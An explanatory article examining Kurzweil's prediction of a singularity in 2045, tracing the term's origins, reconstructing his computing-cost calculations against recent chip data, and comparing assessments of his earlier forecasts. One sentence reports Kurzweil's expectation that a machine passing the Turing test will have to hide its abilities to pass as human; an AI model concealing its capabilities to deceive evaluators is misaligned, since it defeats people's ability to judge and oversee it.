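# Will the technological singularity arrive in 2045? Kurzweil's date and what late predictions do to it

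## What is supposed to happen in 2045?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so profound that human affairs can no longer continue as before. In most versions of the idea, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at intellectual work, including designing the next machines, so that progress is no longer limited to a human pace. The best-known person to put a date on it is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems who later joined Google. Since 2005 he has predicted that the singularity will arrive in 2045, sixteen years after AI reaches human level in 2029.

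Those dates have hardly changed in two decades, but Kurzweil has revised his description of what happens in 2045 a good deal. Other writers use "singularity" to mean different events.

### From an obituary to a forecast

The word "singularity" came into this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found modern computing and died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as they knew it could not go on. Both men would have known the phrase from complex analysis, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. Ulam reported the remark in one sentence, in his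 own words rather than von Neumann's, and mentioned neither a date nor thinking machines. He also wrote that von Neumann had been mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War, but wrong about the new calamity that he thought extremely likely soon after it.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them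 how to control it. Some of Good's contemporaries saw no point in building a machine of ordinary human intelligence, since having children is a cheaper way to produce a mind. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

The third founding text is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. It predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and called its arrival a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge had already used "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 opinion piece, according to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, is the fullest academic treatment of the argument. Vinge described four routes to such intelligence: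 computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that the human–computer route would be much easier than AI alone, and it is the closest of the four to what Kurzweil now predicts.

Vinge also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did.

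### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for all of this at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the mixture annoying and distinguished three schools of thought (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The first is accelerating change. New technology helps people develop more technology, so progress speeds up. In the strong form of the claim, it follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in this group. The second, which he credited to Vinge, is an "event horizon", a limit to prediction like the boundary of a black hole. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you must play chess as well as it does. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each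 improvement in intelligence leads to further improvements, quickly producing minds far smarter than humans.

These ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's growth in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that the world after such AI arrives is unpredictable, and the explosion school expects progress to run much faster than today's trend once machines do the work.

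Kurzweil's schedule is open to the same complaint on a smaller scale. He expects AI to reach human level in 2029, then extrapolates his curves another sixteen years to 2045. That interval looks long if Good was right, and nobody can say much about the end of it if Vinge was right. Kurzweil answers Vinge's point in the questions and answers that accompanied his 2005 book, arguing that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He has no such ready reply about the length of the interval, though a slow intelligence explosion is logically possible.

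How short the interval could be, on paper, comes out in a piece of arithmetic that Chalmers takes from earlier writers. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once machines of human level do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

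Speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule this out, but he still uses the term for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### What Kurzweil means by it

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI, a definition that belongs to none of the three schools. He expects nanotechnology to add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the human brain, expanding intelligence and consciousness so far that we can hardly imagine the result. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for this difficulty and denies that any rate of change will become infinite, since even steep exponential growth stays finite.

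In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity differently. In the questions and answers he wrote for *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes nanorobots in the body and brain and an intimate merger between people and their technology, but he calls this "just the precursor". The singularity comes when machine intelligence can redesign itself in ever-shorter cycles and technical progress becomes too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. This definition combines Good's mechanism with Vinge's consequence. By 2024 he was calling the merger itself the singularity. The two accounts overlap, since people without enhancement cannot keep up in either, but one could easily come true by 2045 without the other.

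The dates, at least, are the same in both books. For 2029, Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass a valid Turing test, conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He first made this prediction in 1999. His version of the test is demanding, and he expects that any machine able to pass it will already be far better than the best humans in most fields. He expects the machine will have to hide this, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it is not a person. He dates the singularity to "around 2045" in one place and "by 2045" in others.

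Kurzweil's 2005 book had the singularity arriving by 2045. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review in the science magazine Nautilus, suggests that the date has slipped in the new book, to "some time in the 2040s". The review offers no quotation for this, and Kurzweil's introduction doesn't support a change of date. He writes there that babies born at the time of writing will be just leaving college when the singularity happens, which would be about 2046. "Around 2045" could cover several years on either side, and the reviewer may have meant no more than that.

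### A billionfold and a millionfold

Kurzweil usually attaches a multiplier to his 2045 prediction. It was a billion in 2005 and a million, or "millions", by 2024. This change would be a retreat by a factor of a thousand only if both numbers multiply the same quantity.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in the year 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, shows that this is a statement about hardware, not about enlarged human minds. It compares the computing capacity that the world produces in a single year with the capacity of all living human brains, which Kurzweil puts at a combined 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps). In the same book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) made a separate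 prediction for the end of the century, by which time he expected the machine part of people's minds to outdo the unaided brain by a factor of trillions of trillions.

Twelve years later, Kurzweil applied the billionfold figure to the growth of human intelligence instead. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created.

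In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts an enlarged mind but no longer uses the billion figure. He writes that we will "extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045", and elsewhere that we will gain millions of times the computational power that biology gave us. The phrase "a millionfold" appears on the publisher's jacket and in the headline of PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, a report on his interview with the Guardian. He also said "many millions fold" on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode.

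So the billion of 2005 and the millions of 2024 are different quantities. The 2005 figure compares a year's output of machines with the whole of humanity, while the 2024 figure compares a person after the merger with the same person before it. They can be put on one scale only by assuming that all the new computing power becomes part of people's minds. Kurzweil's estimate for one brain is 10¹⁶ cps, and a billion times all human brains is 10³⁵ cps. Shared equally among ten billion people, that gives each person 10²⁵ cps, or a billion brains' worth. On this reading the 2017 sentence follows from the 2005 one, and "many millions" is a real reduction, perhaps a hundredfold or more. But Kurzweil never claimed in 2005 that every new computer would become part of somebody's mind, and without that claim the smaller number neither weakens nor confirms his earlier prediction.

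The date still depends on the size of the threshold. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil cited in 2005, changing the threshold by a factor of a thousand moves the date by ten years, or by fewer on the steeper curve behind his date. AI Impacts found no reason for the event to wait for the billionfold threshold, since on Kurzweil's own figures a single year's new machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s. He had judged that this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, similarly objects that Kurzweil does not explain why the milestone is a billion rather than a million or a trillion. The objection is fair, because if he had picked a million in 2005, the same method would have given him a date some years before 2045.

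### Measuring how late a prediction is

A prediction about chess can introduce the terms needed to judge whether such forecasts run late. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000. He meant the best human player, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The victory is the milestone, a dated event that anyone can check. The base year is the year in which the forecaster made the prediction, here 1990. The horizon is the number of years from the base year to the predicted year: 2000 − 1990 = 10. The lag is the year in which the milestone came true minus the year predicted for it: 1997 − 2000 = −3. The minus sign means that it came early. (Kurzweil said "by 2000", so strictly he set a deadline and beat it by three years.)

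The singularity forecast has a base year of 2005 and a horizon of 40 years, four times as long as in the chess example. The Turing test forecast has a base year of 1999 and a horizon of 30 years. Kurzweil repeated both dates in 2024, when they were only 21 and 5 years away, but repeating an old date does not make it a new short-range prediction. A test of whether his distant forecasts slip more than his near ones should therefore measure each horizon from the year he first gave the date.

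A chess match also has a clear result, which the 2045 prediction lacks. The 2029 prediction can be judged, more or less, by the detailed rules for the Turing test that Kurzweil agreed with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur who bet against him. For 2045 he offers a ratio. An economist could at least try to calculate the 2005 version from the world's production of computers. A mind extended "many millions-fold" is harder to measure, because giving a person more computing power need not make them proportionately cleverer.

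### Superintelligence is not the merger

The choice of milestone can shift the answer by a decade or more, even if all of Kurzweil's expectations come true. Kurzweil tells his 2024 readers that they are probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to his 2012 book, which puts that AI before about 2036. He says they are also probably closer to the singularity than to his 1999 book, which puts the singularity before about 2049. The jacket gives the same order, with superintelligent AI in the 2030s and brains connected to it by 2045. By Chalmers's measure, superintelligence is AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If that is the singularity, Kurzweil expects it in the 2030s rather than in 2045. The four-year series of doublings would end in 2033 if it started in 2029.

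Journalists confuse the two events without noticing. Galeon and Reedy explain the singularity as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than human beings. In the same short article, Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and defines the singularity of 2045 as a merger.

The merger also requires more than a clever machine. Letters from Prometheus describes the second of Kurzweil's two steps as an interface between brain and computer that has at least a few million channels, and perhaps a few tens of millions. Surgeons or nanorobots would have to install it, and people would have to want it. Superintelligent AI might speed up that work enormously. But if such AI existed in 2035 and the interface still did not exist in 2045, the singularity would have happened as Good and Vinge understood the word, though not by Kurzweil's 2024 definition.

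## How did Kurzweil calculate 2045, and has computing kept to his curve?

In 2005, Kurzweil arrived at the 2045 date by projecting price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys, rather than by estimating when surgeons or nanorobots could connect brains to computers. He measures price-performance in calculations per second (cps) for 1,000 dollars. The projection depends on a general claim about technology, the law of accelerating returns, and on a few round numbers. Twenty years of new chips now make it possible to check both.

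### The law of accelerating returns

Most people know the growth of computing through Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated this as the latest part of a much longer trend. He plotted the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

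He explained this by the way technologies replace one another. Any single technology follows an S-curve: it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. When it nears its limit, engineers turn to another that can go further. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range AI forecasts, describes the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the first chemistry after the Big Bang, though he uses only the part about computing to calculate 2045.

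The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. As Fisher and Severini recount, he extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's theory can explain why the prediction failed, since coal was a single technology and should have levelled off. But by the same reasoning, his curve can continue only if something replaces the flat integrated circuit. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The AI chips now at the top of his chart are still silicon integrated circuits.

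### The equations

Kurzweil turned the idea into a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

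To make the doubling time shrink, he adds money. Spending on computation, N, grows exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W.

Everything in front of W is the growth rate, and it rises exponentially. The doubling time at any moment is ln 2 divided by that rate, so it falls by the same percentage every year. The solution is a "double exponential", an exponential inside an exponential:

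W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)].

This is the version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book. His 2001 essay contains a slip. The formula there, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc×t))^(Cd×t), simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises along a straight line instead of exponentially. The slip does no harm to his dates, because he took them from a separate curve that he fitted to the historical machines. With S for cps per 1,000 dollars and Y for the year, that curve is

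log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

Its doubling time works out at 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 on the fitted curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The model attributes the acceleration to growth in spending, but the growth Kurzweil expected would produce much faster acceleration than the fitted curve shows. In the model, the doubling time shrinks as fast as spending grows. Kurzweil expected spending on computation to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or nearly 10% a year, which would halve the doubling time every seven or eight years. On the fitted curve, the doubling time shrinks by 1.2% a year and takes 57 years to halve. So the equations show how acceleration could arise,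 but the evidence that it does is the bend in a curve fitted to data from 49 machines.

Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback in the appendix. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to W², or any power of W above one, it would become infinite at a definite date. He rejects this because matter and energy seem finite, and because the double exponential matches his data. 2045 is only the year his smooth curve crosses a threshold he chose.

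### From the curve to the date

Kurzweil's calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from a couple of pages in his 2005 book, compares the computing power of machines with the 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps) he assigns to all living human brains. In 2001 he estimated one brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used a rounder 10¹⁶ cps per brain and ten billion brains, which gives the total of 10²⁶.

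In the early 2030s, he projected, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁷ cps. He assumed that the world would by then be spending 10¹² dollars a year on computation, which is a billion times 1,000 dollars. A year's new machines would therefore supply

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps,

the same as all human brains. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's new machines would supply

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps.

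Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives the famous billion.

Spending stays the same in both steps, so the whole increase comes from price-performance, which has to rise a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶. That takes about 30 doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, there are 13 years to fit them in, which requires one every five months. At the steady yearly doubling Kurzweil usually quotes, they would take until 2062.

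His accelerating curve is not steep enough either. Its doubling time is still eight months in 2045 and does not fall to five until about 2083. The curve passes 10¹⁷ in 2026, earlier than in his calculation, and reaches 10²⁶ in 2049. The appendix also gives "around the year 2049" as the date when 1,000 dollars buys the capacity of the whole human race, so the book dates the same event to both 2045 and 2049. In 2045, the fitted curve would make a year's new machines about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains, not a billion times.

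The most likely explanation is that 10¹⁷ was a cautious figure and 10²⁶ was not. In the questions and answers for the book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computation to match about a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10¹⁹ cps. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then take 23 doublings of just under eight months each, close to what the fitted curve allows. This reading makes the date more coherent but also more dependent on acceleration. If computation per $1,000 instead doubled once a year from 10¹⁹ in 2030, it would reach 10²⁶ in 2053.

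Kurzweil's date depends little on his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. The appendix gives 10¹⁹ cps as the speed needed to simulate every neuron in detail, a thousand times the figure he used. Adopting it would also raise the billionfold threshold a thousandfold, but that would delay the date by only six or seven years because his curve is so steep. If the curve flattens, the date will depend much more on the estimate.

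### Objections to the calculation

The most damaging criticism is AI Impacts' complaint that the billionfold threshold is arbitrary, because the date follows from the threshold. The group allows that a billion might make sense as an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. In that case, 2045 is a latest date rather than a best estimate, though Kurzweil doesn't present it that way.

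AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts all the brains in existence but only one year's output of machines, when he should count all the machines in use. The group expects the difference to be small if hardware lasts only a few years. If production doubles every year, all the machines ever made amount to only twice the latest year's output, so counting them would bring the date forward by one year.

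Software is a larger gap. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the programs to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. AI Impacts replies that he never converts this into a date. Understanding of the brain could grow exponentially and still lag the hardware by decades, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that it was growing exponentially at all. The language models of the 2020s came from training neural networks on huge quantities of text, not from scanning brains. Kurzweil was right that capable software would follow cheap hardware, but not for the reason he gave.

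### Prediction and measurement in 2023

The 2001 essay and the 2005 appendix both predict that $1,000 will buy one human brain's worth of computation, roughly 10¹⁶ cps, around 2023. The questions and answers from 2005 give 2020. In a 2024 interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil gave the latest point on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. This is about two orders of magnitude below the prediction, a shortfall that Letters from Prometheus had also reported. More exactly, the fitted curve was too high by a factor of about 80.

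A few months earlier, in his 2024 TED talk (transcribed by The Singju Post), Kurzweil cited a better chip, a new Nvidia product that he said performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, still only about 1/45 of the curve's value for 2024.

Kurzweil's projections already allow for AI chips doing simpler arithmetic than conventional computers, so a fair comparison with his curve should not give him extra credit for it. In his 2001 essay, he explains that his figures from 2000 onwards assume neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The 2023 point on his chart is Google's TPU v5e, a chip built for such calculations.

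Nevertheless, Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He based this on a dollar then buying about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the current doubling time he gives. The yearly doubling he claimed in 2005 would have multiplied computing power by about 260,000, so computing has fallen behind the schedule he published.

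He has also changed his account of the curve's shape. In 2001 he stressed that his graph was not a straight line, and that the rate of growth was itself growing. In the Science Friday interview he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line means a constant doubling time, which averages about 19 months from 1939 to 2023. It also lacks the second exponential that made 2045 or 2049 possible.

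This change causes a longer delay than the shortfall to date. If computing had reached 10¹⁶ cps in 2023 as predicted, but then doubled every 16 months without speeding up, it would reach 10²⁶ cps in 2067 instead of 2049. Starting from the actual level adds another eight or nine years.

In the same interview, Kurzweil said that matching human ability needs "about a trillion calculations per second", and that computing is on track to supply this by 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, as on his graph, that is 10¹⁵ cps for 1,000 dollars, a tenth of his 2005 figure of 10¹⁶. At 16 months per doubling, chips would pass 10¹⁵ in about 2027 and reach the 2005 figure in about 2031, eight years late.

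### When would 1,000 dollars buy 10²⁶?

Going from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023 to 10²⁶ takes 39.5 doublings, so the arrival date depends almost entirely on how long each one takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the current pace from the chips that companies bought between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so an estimate based on a single year could have been far too low or far too high.

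The pace was slower over a longer period for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Epoch AI's older study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers used in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs overall.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | 1,000 dollars buys 10²⁶ cps in about |
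|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2063 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil, 2024 | 2076 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 2090 |
| 2 years | the usual pace of Moore's law | 2102 |
| 2.95 years | Epoch AI, older data on top GPUs | 2140 |

These dates show when Kurzweil's hardware condition would be met if nothing else changed. They are not forecasts of the singularity, and a trend that lasted for 39 more doublings would be remarkable. Even the earliest date is 18 years after 2045. A doubling time that is a third longer makes the wait from 2023 a third longer, as the first two rows show.

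Letters from Prometheus suggests that 1,000 dollars will buy 10¹⁹ cps at the very most in 2045, and much more likely 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. The upper figure corresponds to a 16-month doubling time. The lower range looks too pessimistic, because at Epoch AI's prices 1,000 dollars already buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ cps in 8-bit arithmetic on Google's TPU v6e. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, it would buy about 10¹⁸ cps in 2045, a hundred-millionth of what Kurzweil's calculation requires.

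### What counts as a calculation

All these figures depend on how precisely the chip calculates. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the H100 6.5 × 10¹³ operations per second for 1,000 dollars in FP16 and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in FP8, based on Nvidia's most favourable figures. The FP32 figure is much lower because the designers devote most of the circuitry to the shorter formats. Epoch AI lists 6.7 × 10¹³ FP32 operations per second for the closely related H200, which at the LessWrong post's price is only 2.2 × 10¹² for 1,000 dollars. Choosing FP32 instead of FP8 therefore changes the result by a factor of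 nearly 60, or about six doublings, and can add ten years to the 2090 date for the same hardware.

The right format depends on how precise a calculation in the brain is, and Kurzweil's estimate of 200 calculations per second per connection does not specify a precision. He was thinking of neural networks, so the short formats seem closer to what he meant. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks FP32 throughout, which keeps the series consistent but leaves out much of the gain AI developers have had.

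Epoch AI's 49% comes from a different method, which multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. The average for purchases at the end of 2025 was 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. For 1,000 dollars, this converts to about 9 × 10¹³ cps in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.8 × 10¹⁴ in 8-bit and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ in 4-bit. Each halving of the number of bits brings the date forward by one doubling, or 1.7 years. Only two halvings remain after 4-bit, because a number needs at least one bit.

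### More money and better programs

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that AI depends on total computation rather than price-performance, and that total computation has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The computation that developers use to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth in training computation comes from higher spending, since the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year.

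Older data on total computation also supported his projection. Letters from Prometheus cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that humanity's computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. If that acceleration continued, annual production would reach 10³⁵ cps by the mid-2040s.

Kurzweil's calculation is about total production, so the reply can be tested on his own terms. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the AI chips sold in 2025 can together perform about 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, equal to three million brains on his estimate. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a single year's new chips would match all human brains in about 2034, close to his "early 2030s". They would reach a billion times that level in about 2056, only eleven years after his date of 2045.

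If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, spending must grow by 68% a year. At that rate, matching all human brains in 2034 would cost nearly 20 trillion dollars that year, and reaching the billionfold level in 2056 would cost around 10¹⁸ dollars, thousands of times the size of today's world economy. Kurzweil's assumption of a trillion dollars a year was sensible, and buyers may well reach it on time. They spent about 60 billion dollars on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 39 billion a year earlier. Holding spending at a trillion gives parity in about 2039 and the billionfold level in 2090. Ten times as much money would bring each date forward by less than six years. Rising budgets can therefore save Kurzweil's date for parity, but they do very little for the billionfold level, which defines his 2045 date.

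Better algorithms are harder to put on the same scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the largest collection of benchmark prices to date, found that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes the fall to better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces together. At that pace the price halves every four or five months, as fast as Kurzweil's 30 doublings in 13 years would require. This is good evidence that a fixed level of ability becomes cheap long before raw computation does. But his threshold for 2045 is a number of calculations per second, which better algorithms don't increase. To count software, he would have to redefine the threshold by what machines can do, and no one has measured a billion times human intelligence that way.

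## How accurate and how late were his earlier predictions?

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and most are about things other than the price of chips. The best test of his judgement is his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short present-tense statements. By his own count, 86% of the statements about 2009 came true. Volunteers who checked the same material put the figure at 30% to 42%, and a strict reader who checked a wider list found 7%.

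Most of that gap comes from how the assessors counted. For the 2045 date, the number of correct predictions matters less than how late his predictions came true, because a prediction counts as wrong whether it comes true two years late or fifty.

### From 94% down to 7%

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reports Kurzweil's reply that the seven were an unfair selection from 108. Kurzweil's own tally was 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong, which he said had been tongue in cheek. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%.

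Later that year he published the full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010), in which he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, so 127 of the 147 (86%) were correct or essentially correct by his assessment. Since his earlier count, he had divided the book into more predictions and become readier to call a success partial.

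Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge the predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through Youtopia, a website that gave volunteers points for good works, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong had also graded ten randomly chosen statements himself and found five more or less true. The data are thin, since the first group supplied only about three judgements per statement.

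A larger exercise in 2020 covered 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them worked through the whole list. They were told to judge the world of 2019, not the pandemic months when they were writing. About 12% of their judgements were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and half "false".

Those shares count judgements rather than predictions. Averaging the grades for each statement gives a worse result, with only 3 of the 105 statements nearest to "true" and 32 at or close to "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, rating them all false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

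The lowest score comes from a 2022 review of a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. His business partner Peter Diamandis had cited the same list in support of the 86% figure. The reviewer checked whether each prediction had come true, as written, by its date, and found that 4 of 59 had. Counting some doubtful items would have made it 7 of 62.

| Assessment | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
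|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, direct volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, Youtopia volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Strict check, 2022 | 59 from several books | 7% | 93% |

### How one book can score both 30% and 86%

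The three totals for 2009 (108, 147 and 172) show how much the count depends on how the assessor divides the text. Dividing it finely tends to help Kurzweil, because many of his bold claims come with a safe one attached. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the sentence scored 50% even though its only bold claim had failed. In his own list, Kurzweil counts the fragment "…which also serves as her phone" as a separate correct prediction. He also credits himself for saying that a satisfactory virtual environment for touch was "not yet available" in 2009.

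Never splitting a prediction into parts is just as misleading. The 2022 check marked wrong the prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had come true. Kurzweil had graded a very similar sentence "essentially correct". The check also marked wrong the prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, because genetic algorithms were not. By then neural networks were the basis of nearly all progress in AI, which few people in 1999 would have expected. Marking the whole prediction wrong gives Kurzweil no credit for the part about neural networks, the most useful thing he said about software.

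Another weakness of the Wikipedia list is that it paraphrases Kurzweil's predictions. It includes a prediction that most books will be read on screens by 2009. Kurzweil wrote that "the majority of reading is done on displays", which covers email, text messages and web pages and is far easier to satisfy.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what words such as "common" and "routinely" mean. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009 and marked this correct. In the same entry, he cites a forecast that chips using the most promising 3D technique would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images and marked that correct too, though he conceded that most American mobile networks did not yet offer video calls. Part of his evidence is Apple's FaceTime, which came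 out in June 2010. He also stands by his prediction of ten years of continuous economic expansion up to 2009, arguing that he had allowed for "occasional corrections".

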